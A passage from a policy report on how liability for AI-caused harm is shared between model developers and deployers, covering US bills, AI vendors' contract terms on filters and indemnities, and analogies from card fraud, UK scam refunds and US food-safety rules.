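| What the deployer did | Substantial modification? | Can the deployer leave the case? |
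|---|---|---|
| Added the filter that the developer recommended | No | Yes |
| Added a poor filter of its own choice | Probably not | Probably |
| Weakened a filter that the developer supplied | Only if the developer neither allowed nor expected the change | Yes, unless the change was a substantial modification |

The firm that used the recommended filter can easily defend itself, because the developer authorised the change and the filter only reduced risk. The developer would have to compensate the family if its model was defective. That seems fair if the developer recommended the filter without checking whether it caught the model's own failures.

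The bill barely distinguishes between the two firms, though the one with the poor filter ought to be in a worse position. Developers expect their customers to add filters, and even a poor filter usually makes the product slightly safer than having none. A filter that misses every accident and half of everything else could still "solely" reduce risk. The definition does not depend on whether the firm chose the filter carefully.

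The firm would lose this protection if its filter both created a new risk and changed the product in a way the developer had neither allowed nor expected. For example, a crude filter on the word "suicide" might block a reply giving a distressed child a helpline number. The phrase "new or additional risk" is also hard to apply to filters, because a filter normally reduces a risk the model already had. If courts took the phrase literally, the exception might not cover ordinary filters, though most would fall outside it anyway because developers anticipate them.

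The result for a firm that weakened a filter depends on what the developer's settings allow and what the developer could expect. Microsoft, for example, authorises customers to change its filters' severity settings but requires approval to switch the filters off. Even an unauthorised change falls outside the definition if the developer could reasonably have anticipated it. A deployer could therefore defend itself, oddly, by showing that other customers often bypassed the same filter.

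If the developer neither allowed nor expected the deployer to weaken the filter, doing so would probably count as altering the design that the developer had tested, and the deployer would be liable as a developer. The original developer would escape strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. If the original developer's model should have refused the request, both companies would remain defendants.

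The bill is unclear about how the developer and deployer would then share the loss. It makes each company jointly and severally liable, which points to liability for the whole loss, but "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which points to liability for a share. If the developer was 30% at fault and the deployer had only $50,000, the family would collect the full $300,000 on the first reading and $140,000 on the second.

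The bill's main weakness is that it protects careless deployers. As in the earlier example where the developer paid for everything, deployers would have little reason to spend money on good filters. Congress could largely correct this by letting courts dismiss a deployer from a lawsuit only if it had taken reasonable care in choosing and configuring its safeguards.

State law might fill the gap in the meantime. The dismissal rule covers suits brought under the bill, which displaces state law only where the two conflict and lets states keep stronger protections. A family could add a state negligence claim against the deployer, but the deployer would argue that the claim conflicts with its right to be dismissed from the case.

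The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened earlier. National Law Review notes that this could raise concerns about fairness and due process. The bill would also restrict contract terms that limit liability. But wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act* lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

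### Federal proposals from autumn 2026

Newer proposals focus more on AI agents that harm outsiders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an insurer's AI assistant broke into another company's computers, that company could sue the developer without first working out whether the insurer's filter should have stopped the assistant.

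That would be less useful to the girl in the kitchen, because she was a user rather than an outsider and the model gave her advice instead of acting against her. The draft leaves room for stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes it as a "floor – not a ceiling". The draft was not law as of 4 December 2026, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after passage.

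Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act has a similar aim. The bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed a different division. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that AI firms would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) adds that the senators' bill covers hacking incidents and includes criminal and civil liability. Unlike the AI LEAD Act, this approach would make reckless deployers liable in their own right even if they had not modified the AI system.

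Recklessness is a high standard, though, because it generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk. A bank that chose a poor filter after a hurried comparison would be careless but probably not reckless. At a Senate hearing on the subject, the law professor Paul Ohm instead urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. He also noted that some criminal laws require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

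The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March 2026, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). This proposal comes closest to treating developers and deployers alike, but a jury would still have to decide how much care each company owed when it expected the other to prevent the same harm.

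### State laws and model bills

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law covers both developers and deployers but doesn't set how to divide the loss between them. Each can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that the other was at fault.

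Another California law, SB 243, regulates companies that offer companion chatbots to the public. They must maintain a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and take certain precautions with users they know are minors. People injured by a violation can sue the company. If the company rents its model from a developer, these duties fall on the company as the deployer, and the developer can be sued only under other laws. A homework helper is probably not a companion chatbot, but a talking bear that acts as a child's friend might be.

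California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for severe risks and report serious incidents. State officials enforce these duties, and neither law gives an injured user a new claim for damages. Both laws address catastrophes far more than smaller harms, such as unsafe answers to homework questions.

Texas has moved towards protecting suppliers. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids certain intentional misuses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm. When the state sues under the act, a company is not liable merely because someone else used its system in a forbidden way. This protection does not cover a family's ordinary negligence suit.

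The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, wants states to go much further towards developer liability. Its model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat the developer of an advanced model as its manufacturer unless a third party altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Deployers could also be jointly and severally liable, with each party's share reflecting its actual contribution to the harm, according to the institute's summary. A deployer with a poor filter could therefore not escape liability as easily as under the AI LEAD Act, but the bill does not specify how courts should calculate each company's contribution.

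### Proposals to limit developers' liability

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in return for publishing information about how they trained their models and how the models are meant to work. VentureBeat (2025) called it the first stand-alone bill to combine such a shield with disclosure requirements. The bill concerns professionals, such as doctors, who use AI when serving clients. It extends the reasoning about knowledgeable intermediaries, since a doctor who knows how a tool tends to fail can check its advice and the patient usually can't.

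The shield is easiest to justify when the published information includes the failures that matter to the professional. A doctor cannot compensate for a weakness that the developer never tested for, so the shield could also reward a developer for not looking for it. The shield would be a poor model for children's products, where no trained person checks the answer before the user sees it.

Under an Illinois bill, SB 3444, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could be deemed to comply with a state duty if it agreed to follow certain EU requirements or gave a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. This would spare developers from meeting several overlapping standards, but a federal evaluation for weapons risks would provide little evidence about how a model answers children.

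In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI endorsed liability for severe harms with no blanket safe harbour, meaning no general protection from claims. However, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that the blueprint states this only as a single principle, without a workable standard. The blueprint therefore doesn't settle what OpenAI should pay when a customer's filter has also failed.

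Congress could also limit developers' duties by overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, includes a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If states could still regulate finished products, their new safety rules would apply mainly to deployers. That could recreate the situation in Laufer and colleagues' game where only one side faces a minimum safety standard, unless federal duties or ordinary negligence claims gave developers enough reason to maintain their own safeguards.

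## Contract terms that move responsibility between developer and deployer

Most firms that pay to use a model have agreed with its developer on who bears certain losses, usually by clicking to accept terms they could not negotiate. Those terms affect which company ultimately bears the cost of an injured child's claim, and can reverse a court's division of that cost, but the claim itself doesn't depend on them.

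### The standard terms compared

OpenAI issued a services agreement for business customers in May 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, a new version took effect on 1 January 2026 with the same cap on damages and the same duty to arbitrate disputes.

The table compares the May 2025 agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) and Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*. The entries on Google's cap, suspensions and customer indemnity come from ConductAtlas. The last column covers the Apache License 2.0, a general software licence that several developers, including OpenAI, have used to release open-weight models.

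| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Apache License 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2025, since updated | As posted on 23 November 2026 | Gemini API terms of May 2024, since replaced; Google Cloud terms as summarised in 2026 | Code of conduct, November 2024; copyright rules, April 2026 | January 2004 |
| Who makes sure outputs suit the product | Customer | Customer | Customer, who may weaken filters only if necessary | Customer, who must test and add safeguards | User |
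| What the supplier disclaims | Any promise beyond matching its documentation | Accuracy and fitness for a purpose | Accuracy; outputs may be offensive | Filter quality may vary with language and set-up | All warranties |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | In the customer's main agreement | No liability, as far as the law allows |
| Claims the supplier covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, for listed services | Intellectual property, if required safeguards are on | None |
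| Claims the customer covers | Those about its application | Those about its inputs or forbidden uses | Those about its data or applications | In the customer's main agreement | Those from any warranty it adds |
| When the supplier may suspend access | Breach, legal duty or security emergency | Suspected breach, legal problem or risk to the service | Breach not fixed within 24 hours | In the customer's main agreement | Never; the user has a copy |
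| What the customer must report | Unauthorised account access | A compromised account | Nothing in the Gemini API terms | Nothing specific, but it must set up feedback channels | Nothing |

The reporting duties in these terms cover hacked accounts but not injuries to users. If a homework-help company learned that its product had put a child in hospital, the terms would not clearly require it to tell the developer.

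OpenAI must notify customers if an update materially reduces what its services can do. A customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. But an update that makes a model refuse fewer dangerous requests doesn't obviously reduce what the services can do, so OpenAI might not notify the homework firm of the change that matters most to it.

Open-weight licences also differ in when a firm must cover the developer's losses. Under the Apache licence, it must do so only if it offers its own customers a warranty and the developer becomes liable because of it. Meta's April 2025 licence for its Llama 4 models requires users to cover Meta against any third-party claim arising from their use of the models.

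### How an indemnity can undo a court's division

Suppose the homework firm pays its developer $2,000 a month, and a court orders each company to pay half of the girl's $300,000. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, customers cover OpenAI's losses from third-party claims related to their applications, and the liability cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. A developer with these terms could demand that the firm repay its $150,000 and its legal fees. The firm could recover at most $24,000 on its own claim under the agreement, unless the developer had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully.

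The firm could still contest the demand, because many American courts read an indemnity narrowly if it would make one company pay for another's negligence. This clause doesn't mention OpenAI's negligence. The indemnity is also worth little if the firm has only $50,000, though it would be worth far more if the deployer were a bank.

Anthropic's customers give a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to their inputs and to uses that break Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could argue that a claim about the answer is related to the girl's question, which was an input. The firm has the stronger argument that the indemnity doesn't cover the claim, because the terms define inputs and outputs separately and the dangerous steps were in the output.

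Anthropic's liability cap is harder to avoid than OpenAI's. It expressly covers negligence and strict product liability, with no exception for gross negligence. OpenAI's cap limits liability "under the agreement", so a customer can more easily argue that it can seek a contribution under ordinary law.

A failure of the developer's model can put the deployer in breach of contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to use its services to expose minors to age-inappropriate content. If a talking bear discusses sex with a child, the toymaker may have broken this rule, even though OpenAI's model produced the words. The breach would give OpenAI grounds to suspend the toymaker, as it did with FoloToy, and a second basis for claiming an indemnity. It would also remove the toymaker's protection against paying for indirect losses. A fairer rule would put the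 toymaker in breach only if its own safeguards fell short.

### Copyright cover that depends on filters

Copyright indemnities have the most detailed terms about filters. Microsoft (2024) promises to defend commercial customers whom a third party sues for copyright infringement over its AI services, and to pay any judgment or settlement, provided that the customers used the built-in guardrails and filters.

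Some products, such as Microsoft's Copilot assistants, have safety systems that customers can't change. A firm that builds on Azure OpenAI can change many of the settings, so Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists what it has to keep running. As of April 2026, a firm selling a writing assistant needs:

- a system prompt that directs the model to avoid copyright infringement;
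- a report of its own tests for copied material, and action on any significant copying that continues;
- a filter for known protected text, set to block; and
- a filter for jailbreak attempts, set to block.

For a coding assistant, the filter for protected code may label a match instead of blocking it, if the firm follows the licence cited in the label. The firm usually has six months to adopt a new requirement. When it asks Microsoft to defend it against a claim, it has to prove that it met all the requirements.

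Suppose the firm switches off the jailbreak filter because it keeps interrupting crime novelists. A user then makes an ordinary request and receives a page copied from another author's novel. The filter would not have prevented this, but Microsoft requires every listed safeguard in the product that delivered the text, even one that was irrelevant to the claim. The firm would probably have to pay for its own defence and any damages.

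A firm can also lose copyright coverage by choosing faster output. Microsoft's asynchronous setting shows text before the filter has finished checking it. If the filter later flags the text as protected, Microsoft's copyright commitment doesn't apply to it.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude copyright claims from cover where the customer or its users disabled, ignored or did not use "any relevant" citation, filtering or safety feature. The word "relevant" should help a firm if the filter it didn't use had nothing to do with the claim. But the terms also exclude output that the customer modified or used in combination with another company's products. A deployer that has an outside guard model rewrite some answers has arguably done both. The second exclusion discourages firms from adding independent filters, which may be the most likely to catch what the developer's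 own safeguards miss.

Anthropic's terms handle this better. They also exclude combinations with other companies' technology, but only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination, so adding a filter that played no part in the copying should not reduce the customer's protection.

Conditions like these give deployers a financial reason to leave filters on, without a court having to decide what a careful company would have done. But they mostly require that a filter is running, not that it works. Microsoft goes further by requiring a report of tests the customer has run on its own finished product. This is an unusual duty for a contract to impose, but the tests cover only copied material.

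### No matching promise for injuries

None of these published supplier indemnities covers claims for physical or psychological harm. Google Cloud (2026) also limits its additional indemnity to a list of services, which in April included generally available Gemini models used through its business platform. The developer may defend the firm if the homework helper gives a user a copied poem, but the firm may have to defend the developer if the helper gives her instructions that put her in hospital.

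Copyright claims are probably easier to cover than injury claims because filters work best on text that is known in advance. This gives a supplier reason to limit injury cover or charge more for it, but not necessarily to refuse it.

Large buyers can get better terms. In the US government version of its services agreement, approved on 30 April 2026, OpenAI accepts that the cap doesn't apply to personal injury or death resulting from its negligence. The government gives no indemnity in return, and OpenAI can't suspend an agency merely for breaking its policies. These terms are still much weaker than Microsoft's copyright promise, because OpenAI doesn't agree to defend the agency or pay an injured person's claim against it. The exception also doesn't mention psychological harm, so an agency would have to argue that "personal injury" includes it.

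Developers could apply Microsoft's model of a conditional promise to injuries. In March 2026, OpenAI released safety policies that firms can use in products for teenagers, including one on dangerous activities, the category missing from the homework firm's filter. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI intends the policies as a starting point, not a guarantee. A firm that adopts them may get a safer product, but OpenAI doesn't promise to share the cost if they fail. OpenAI could offer limited injury cover to firms that ran the policies, tested the result and reported problems.

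### Who tests the assembled product

Cloud companies publish shared-responsibility tables to show which security tasks customers must handle themselves. Microsoft's version for AI has three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use the application. A customer has more tasks if it builds an application instead of buying a finished one, and more still if it runs its own model.

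Such a table can show who secures the servers and who writes the system prompt. But it lists the model's and the application's safety systems in separate rows, so each can have an owner while nobody is assigned to check whether both miss the same requests. It also does not specify who pays for a joint test, receives the results or repeats the test after an update.

In practice, testing falls to the customer. Microsoft's *Harms mitigation strategies with Azure AI*, as posted in May 2024, tells customers to test the filters in their own application, because the application's design can change how the filters behave. Microsoft's code of conduct also requires customers to test their applications thoroughly. Neither instruction provides the test results a deployer would need for the model without filters.

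OpenAI makes customers solely responsible for judging whether outputs suit their product, but its usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". The policies allow model evaluation and product development within their limits, so a homework-help firm can presumably test its product with ordinary questions from children. It is less clear whether the firm may send thousands of jailbreak attempts through its own product.

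The ban makes sense because an attacker could otherwise claim to be a tester. OpenAI could keep it and still give paying customers a standing right to attack their own applications from a registered account. Until it does, a careful deployer should get written permission before testing. If OpenAI refused, it would find it hard to blame the customer for skipping those tests.

### What insurance covers

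A firm's promise to pay for an injury is worth only what the firm can pay, so insurance matters a great deal in chains that include small deployers. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. If the homework firm's insurer has added this exclusion, the firm's general liability policy may not cover the accident in the girl's kitchen, even though it would cover a visitor's fall in the office.

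Other insurers have started to sell special cover for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London backed policies from the company Armilla that pay for certain legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy suits a bank whose assistant suddenly becomes less accurate, but it may not help the provider of a homework helper that mishandles innocent chemistry questions. If nobody tested the helper on those questions, it may still be performing as well as it did in testing.

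The homework firm should therefore ask its insurer whether its policy covers injuries, including psychological ones, caused by a model's answers. It should also ask whether the policy covers the indemnity it gave the developer, because liability policies often restrict cover for obligations that a firm takes on only by contract. A developer that relies on its customers' indemnities has good reason to ask for the same information.

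### What a contract cannot change

The girl never agreed to the contract between the developer and the homework firm, so its liability caps don't limit her claim against either company. Her parents may have accepted the firm's own terms when they subscribed, but American states differ on whether a parent can waive a child's claim in advance. A younger brother hurt in the same kitchen would have an even stronger argument that the terms don't bind him.

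A term supplying the model "as is" would be no defence to the girl's claim in Lithuania, because the EU's Product Liability Directive bars contract terms that limit liability to an injured person. The companies can still agree on how to share the cost between themselves, subject to national law.

The AI LEAD Act, the American bill that largely spares deployers from liability, would also restrict terms in developers' contracts with deployers if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. A court might well find a $24,000 cap unreasonable for a $300,000 injury, but the same cap could be reasonable if a chatbot lost a shop a few sales. The bill would make it harder for large developers to use standard terms to pass their liability on to deployers.

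The EU's AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, which could include the makers of both the model and the filter. The agreement could provide for joint testing, but the Act doesn't require the companies to decide who pays if the model and the filter both fail.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms send disputes with customers to private arbitrators, while an injured family can usually go to court. A jury could find the developer 60% at fault, and an arbitrator could then enforce an indemnity that makes the deployer pay the whole cost. Because arbitration is usually confidential, other companies would learn little from the decision. Private arbitration may be one reason courts have said so little about dividing such losses.

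### Clauses for the case where both layers fail

A better contract would settle most of these questions before an accident. In plain words, it could provide:

1. Before launch and after each major update, the developer tells the deployer how often the bare model fails on the kinds of request the product will receive. It says whom the testers posed as and which users and subjects they left out. The deployer shares its filter's categories, settings and test results.
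2. Before launch and at least once a year, the companies send the same prompts through the bare model, each filter and the finished product. They include innocent questions, long conversations and repeated attacks. The developer permits these tests in writing and doesn't treat them as abuse.
3. Each company gives 30 days' notice of a change that could affect what the product refuses or blocks, including a new audience. The developer keeps the old version available for another 30 days. Either company may make an urgent safety fix immediately if it tells the other within a day.
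4. Each company reports a serious injury to the other within 24 hours of learning about it. It reports a pattern of dangerous answers within a week, even if a filter blocked them all.
5. Each layer records its decisions, along with the time, software version and settings. The companies keep these records for ten years. The deployer keeps the text of conversations for 30 days, with parents' consent where the users are children, and longer only if somebody reports harm.
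6. The companies first make sure that the injured person receives full compensation. They then share the cost according to the risk that each one's carelessness added, as estimated from the joint tests. If the tests can't show this, or if neither was careless, they pay equally. No cap or indemnity changes these shares, and a company that withheld a result can't benefit from the gap.
7. Each company carries at least $1 million of insurance that expressly covers injuries caused by generative AI.

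In the earlier example of a split by added risk, the homework firm would owe $75,000 but has only $50,000, so its insurer would cover at least the remaining $25,000.

The fifth clause departs most from current practice. Google Cloud's July 2025 guidance describes storing suspicious prompts for up to 30 days, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to delete most customer content within 30 days after the agreement ends, but a family may not sue until years later. Records of each layer's decisions would still show which version was running and whether a filter had failed, so no one would need to keep a decade of children's conversations. The deployer would have to store the recent text itself, because OpenAI requires zero data retention on its side for children under 13.

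Developers have good reason to hesitate before helping to test a customer's product, because in the United States that help could count as evidence that they took part in its design. The contract could describe the tests as safety checks only, but that description wouldn't bind an injured person or a court. Legislators could remove the problem by specifying that joint safety testing alone doesn't make a supplier liable for the finished product.

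The other reason is cost, since a developer won't run a $20,000 test for a customer that pays $24,000 a year. It could instead test its model once with a host's default filter and a standard set of children's questions, then offer the results and these terms to every firm that keeps the same settings. That would spread the cost over many customers. A firm that wanted a different filter would have to pay for its own test or accept a larger share of the loss.

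## Payment fraud and food safety, where written rules divide responsibility

For payment cards, bank transfers and food ingredients, a card network or a regulator has written one rule for all the firms in the chain, instead of letting them divide responsibility in separate contracts. In each case, two firms could prevent the same harm, and each had some reason to leave prevention to the other.

### Counterfeit cards in American shops

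The bank that issues a payment card decides whether to put a chip in it, and the shop decides whether to install a terminal that reads chips. The older magnetic stripe carries the same data every time, so a thief who copies the data can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes old codes useless. This protection works only if the card has a chip and the terminal can read it. American banks and shops therefore each had reason to wait for the other to spend money first.

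To end the waiting, the main card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, changed their own rules from October 2015 so that the side that had not adopted chips bore the loss from a counterfeit card used in a shop. Cardholders owed little or nothing either way.

| Who bears the loss | Terminal reads chips | Terminal reads only stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Bank had issued a chip card | Bank | Shop |
| Bank had issued a stripe-only card | Bank | Bank |

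Banks had generally paid in all four situations before, so the change affected only one of them. If neither side had adopted chips, the bank still bore the whole loss. The networks never tried to divide a loss between two parties that had both fallen short, which is the hardest case for AI.

The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) compares the year of the change with the year after it. Remote fraud is fraud in payments made online, by phone or by post.

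| Card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Remote | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

Fraud in shops fell by $0.77 billion, but remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Chips don't protect purchases in which the buyer types in a card number, so criminals with stolen numbers had good reason to move online. Online shopping was growing anyway, but US online retail sales rose only about 15% in 2016, less than half as fast as remote fraud. Remote card fraud also rose in Britain after its own liability shift in 2005, more than doubling in four years.

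The movement of fraud online also changed who paid for it, because shops usually bear the loss from remote card fraud. A bank that looked only at its own accounts would therefore have overestimated the benefit of the new rule.

Chips probably caused much of the fall in fraud at shops, though other causes may have contributed. Thieves had stolen tens of millions of card numbers from the retailers Target and Home Depot in 2013 and 2014, and counterfeiting might have declined anyway as banks replaced those cards. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with working chip terminals was 76% lower in December 2018 than in September 2015. That figure excludes shops that still read stripes, where counterfeiters could continue as before.

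The rule was simple to apply, but it sometimes penalised shops for delays they couldn't control. A Florida grocer sued the networks in 2016, alleging that it had bought chip terminals but was paying for counterfeit fraud while it waited for the certification required to switch them on. The same year, Visa temporarily stopped banks from passing on counterfeit losses below $25.

### Bank transfers by people who were tricked

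In Britain, criminals often pose as a bank's fraud team, a romantic partner or an investment adviser and persuade people to send them money. The industry calls these authorised push payment (APP) scams, because the victim approves the transfer. The sending firm, usually the victim's bank, can question or stop an unusual payment. The receiving firm provides the account that the criminal controls and can check it for signs of someone collecting and moving stolen money.

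Many large banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. Its members returned 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned. Firms outside the code returned 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee. The firms that received the payments generally paid nothing.

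Since 7 October 2024, the two firms have had to split the refund equally. If a victim loses £10,000, the sending firm has five business days to refund the money, though it can pause this period to gather evidence. It may hold back up to £100. If it holds back the full £100, it pays the victim £9,900 and collects £4,950 from the receiving firm. It still collects only £4,950 if it refunds the full £10,000.

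The mandatory refund is limited to £85,000 per claim. The regulator had first announced a limit of £415,000 (Duncan, 2023, *PSR’s new APP fraud reimbursement requirement puts UK ‘at the forefront’*). The lower limit affects few people, since more than 99% of eligible claims fall below it.

A firm can refuse a refund if the customer took part in the fraud or was grossly negligent, which means much more than ordinary carelessness. The firm has to prove the negligence, and it can't refuse on that ground if the customer's vulnerability contributed to the loss. It can also reject a claim made more than 13 months after the last payment. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025) doesn't cover international payments, payments for unlawful purposes or disputes with genuine sellers. It also excludes cases where someone moves money to their own account at a cryptocurrency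 exchange and pays the criminal from there.

The sending firm alone decides whether a claim qualifies, after giving the receiving firm a chance to supply evidence. It bears half the cost, so it has little reason to be generous at the other firm's expense. Sharing the cost also gives it a reason to be too strict, but the customer can complain to an ombudsman.

### Why the regulator chose equal shares

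The split was meant to give both firms, particularly the receiving one, a reason to prevent scams. Receiving firms had been providing criminals with accounts at little cost to themselves. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) describes the split as "not an attempt at a fine-tuned allocation".

Several payment firms wanted a split that rewarded better prevention. The regulator saw merit in this but lacked the data to calculate such a split, and asked Pay.UK, which runs the payment system, to look at a more refined method. The regulator rejected a fixed but unequal split, such as 70:30, because the right percentages would be hard to determine and an unequal split would give the two firms different incentives.

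The Payment Systems Regulator had also proposed letting firms negotiate their own shares, but dropped the idea after hearing that negotiations could delay refunds, add costs and favour large firms. Some respondents pointed out that nobody had used the voluntary code's procedure for disputing shares. A homework firm arguing with a large developer over percentages would face the same disadvantage as a small payment firm arguing with a large bank.

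### What happened to scams after October 2024

Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that, by the end of March 2026, firms had refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims. They had closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected only 3% because the customer took too little care. The 88% excludes claims that firms judged ineligible, and nearly a third of the 438,300 claims fell outside the rule. Frontier Economics found that refunds rose from 54% of all confirmed scam losses before the rule to 65% after it.

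Scams also declined, at least at first. Their monthly value was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in the last nine months of 2023, a reduction equivalent to £73 million a year. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent, so a drop in payments can't explain the change.

The rule applied to all the payment firms at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Frontier Economics therefore looked at whether fraud fell most at the firms that stood to lose the most. For each firm, it compared fraud before and after the rule, measured as a share of the money the firm sent or received.

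| | Five firms with the highest earlier rates | Five firms with the lowest earlier rates |
|---|---|---|
| Scam money received | Fell by 52% to 94% | Fell by up to 23%; at some firms it did not fall |
| Scam money sent | Fell by 43% to 88% | Ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise |

This pattern suggests that liability made a difference, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If a firm has an unusually bad nine months, its next year will probably be better whatever the regulator does. Firms with poor controls also had the easiest improvements left to make.

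The firms' accounts of their own decisions are more persuasive. One that had not followed the voluntary code told Frontier Economics that the new costs led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". Another, which already refunded victims, said that without the rule it would not have made major changes at that time to its checks on accounts receiving stolen money. An economist would expect these checks to improve when receiving firms start to pay.

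The equal split could also have encouraged free-riding, because a bank that used to fund its customers' refunds alone could now recover half. Instead, firms reported strengthening their checks on both outgoing and incoming payments. They had other reasons to do so, including keeping customers' trust, and every firm that sends payments also receives them, so it can be liable in either role. A company that only builds AI models or only deploys them isn't exposed in both roles.

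Part of the fall may reflect scams that moved elsewhere. Losses on international transfers, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though this growth began before the regulator settled the details of the rule. Britain had also extended a service that checks whether a recipient's name matches the account, but most payments already had this check in 2023.

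The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the fall to the policy. Frontier Economics calls the policy a key driver but could not measure its exact effect.

The evaluation also counted only scams that victims reported within six months. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that this misses many romance and investment scams, which can run for months or years before the victim realises. Frontier Economics acknowledges the gap. It explains that UK Finance's rising figures count claims when firms close them, so many of the 2025 claims probably concerned scams from before the rule.

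That explanation gets weaker with time. In the first half of 2026, losses from APP scams reached £316 million, 22% more than a year earlier, according to UK Finance figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Even with a delay of 18 months, many of those scams would have happened after October 2024. The new figures include payments the rule doesn't cover, so they don't show that it has failed, but they make the first-year fall a poor guide to its lasting effect.

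The financial costs and benefits are also close. Firms spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, which reduces the £73 million saving to a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier Economics then added £18 million for a likely fall in scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracted £39 million on the assumption that the rule caused the whole rise in international scams. The result ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects the true benefit to be positive, because scams would probably have grown without the rule.

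Firms have applied the less precise parts of the rule very differently. One rejected more than a quarter of claims because the customer had taken too little care, while others never used that exception. The regulator planned to consult on greater consistency before the end of 2026. The equal split leaves much less room for variation because it doesn't require firms to judge how careful the customer was.

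Online platforms and phone companies pay nothing under the rule, although 69% of cases start on online platforms. Calls and texts account for 12% of cases but 31% of the money lost. A regulator could similarly leave out the model developer by dividing AI losses only between the deployer and the company supplying its filter.

### Food hazards left to the next company

A company that grinds pepper knows the pepper may contain salmonella. It could treat the pepper with steam or sell it untreated to a soup factory that will boil it anyway. Doing both would often waste money, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows the company to leave control of the hazard to its customer under a 2015 rule, 21 CFR 117.136.

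The pepper company must state in the documents accompanying the product that it is "not processed to control" salmonella. The parallel rule for animal food, which eCFR publishes, uses the same wording. The company must also obtain a written assurance from its customer every year. What the customer promises depends on its place in the chain:

- A soup factory covered by the FDA's hazard-control rules promises that it follows procedures to control the salmonella.
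- A restaurant, which those rules generally don't cover, promises to prepare the food according to the safety rules that apply to it.
- A distributor promises to pass on the warning and to sell only to buyers that agree in writing to control the hazard or obtain a similar assurance from their own customers.

The soup factory must acknowledge that it "assumes legal responsibility" for acting on its assurance and keeping records, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rule. If either company ends the arrangement in writing, the pepper company becomes responsible again that day for complying with the rule. The pepper company can also rely on another documented system that ensures the hazard is controlled at a later stage, under the version in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.117.136* (2025). It needs no assurance for food that nobody could eat unprocessed,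 such as raw coffee beans.

These promises settle who must control the hazard, but a diner who falls ill can generally still sue either company.

The paperwork soon became a problem. Suppose the pepper company sells through ten distributors, and each supplies 300 restaurants. The pepper company needs ten assurances a year, but the 3,000 restaurants also have to make written promises to their distributors. A distributor that carries untreated ingredients from fifty manufacturers may have to arrange these promises for all fifty. Food Safety Magazine reports that the FDA heard some supply chains would need "vastly more written assurances" than it had expected.

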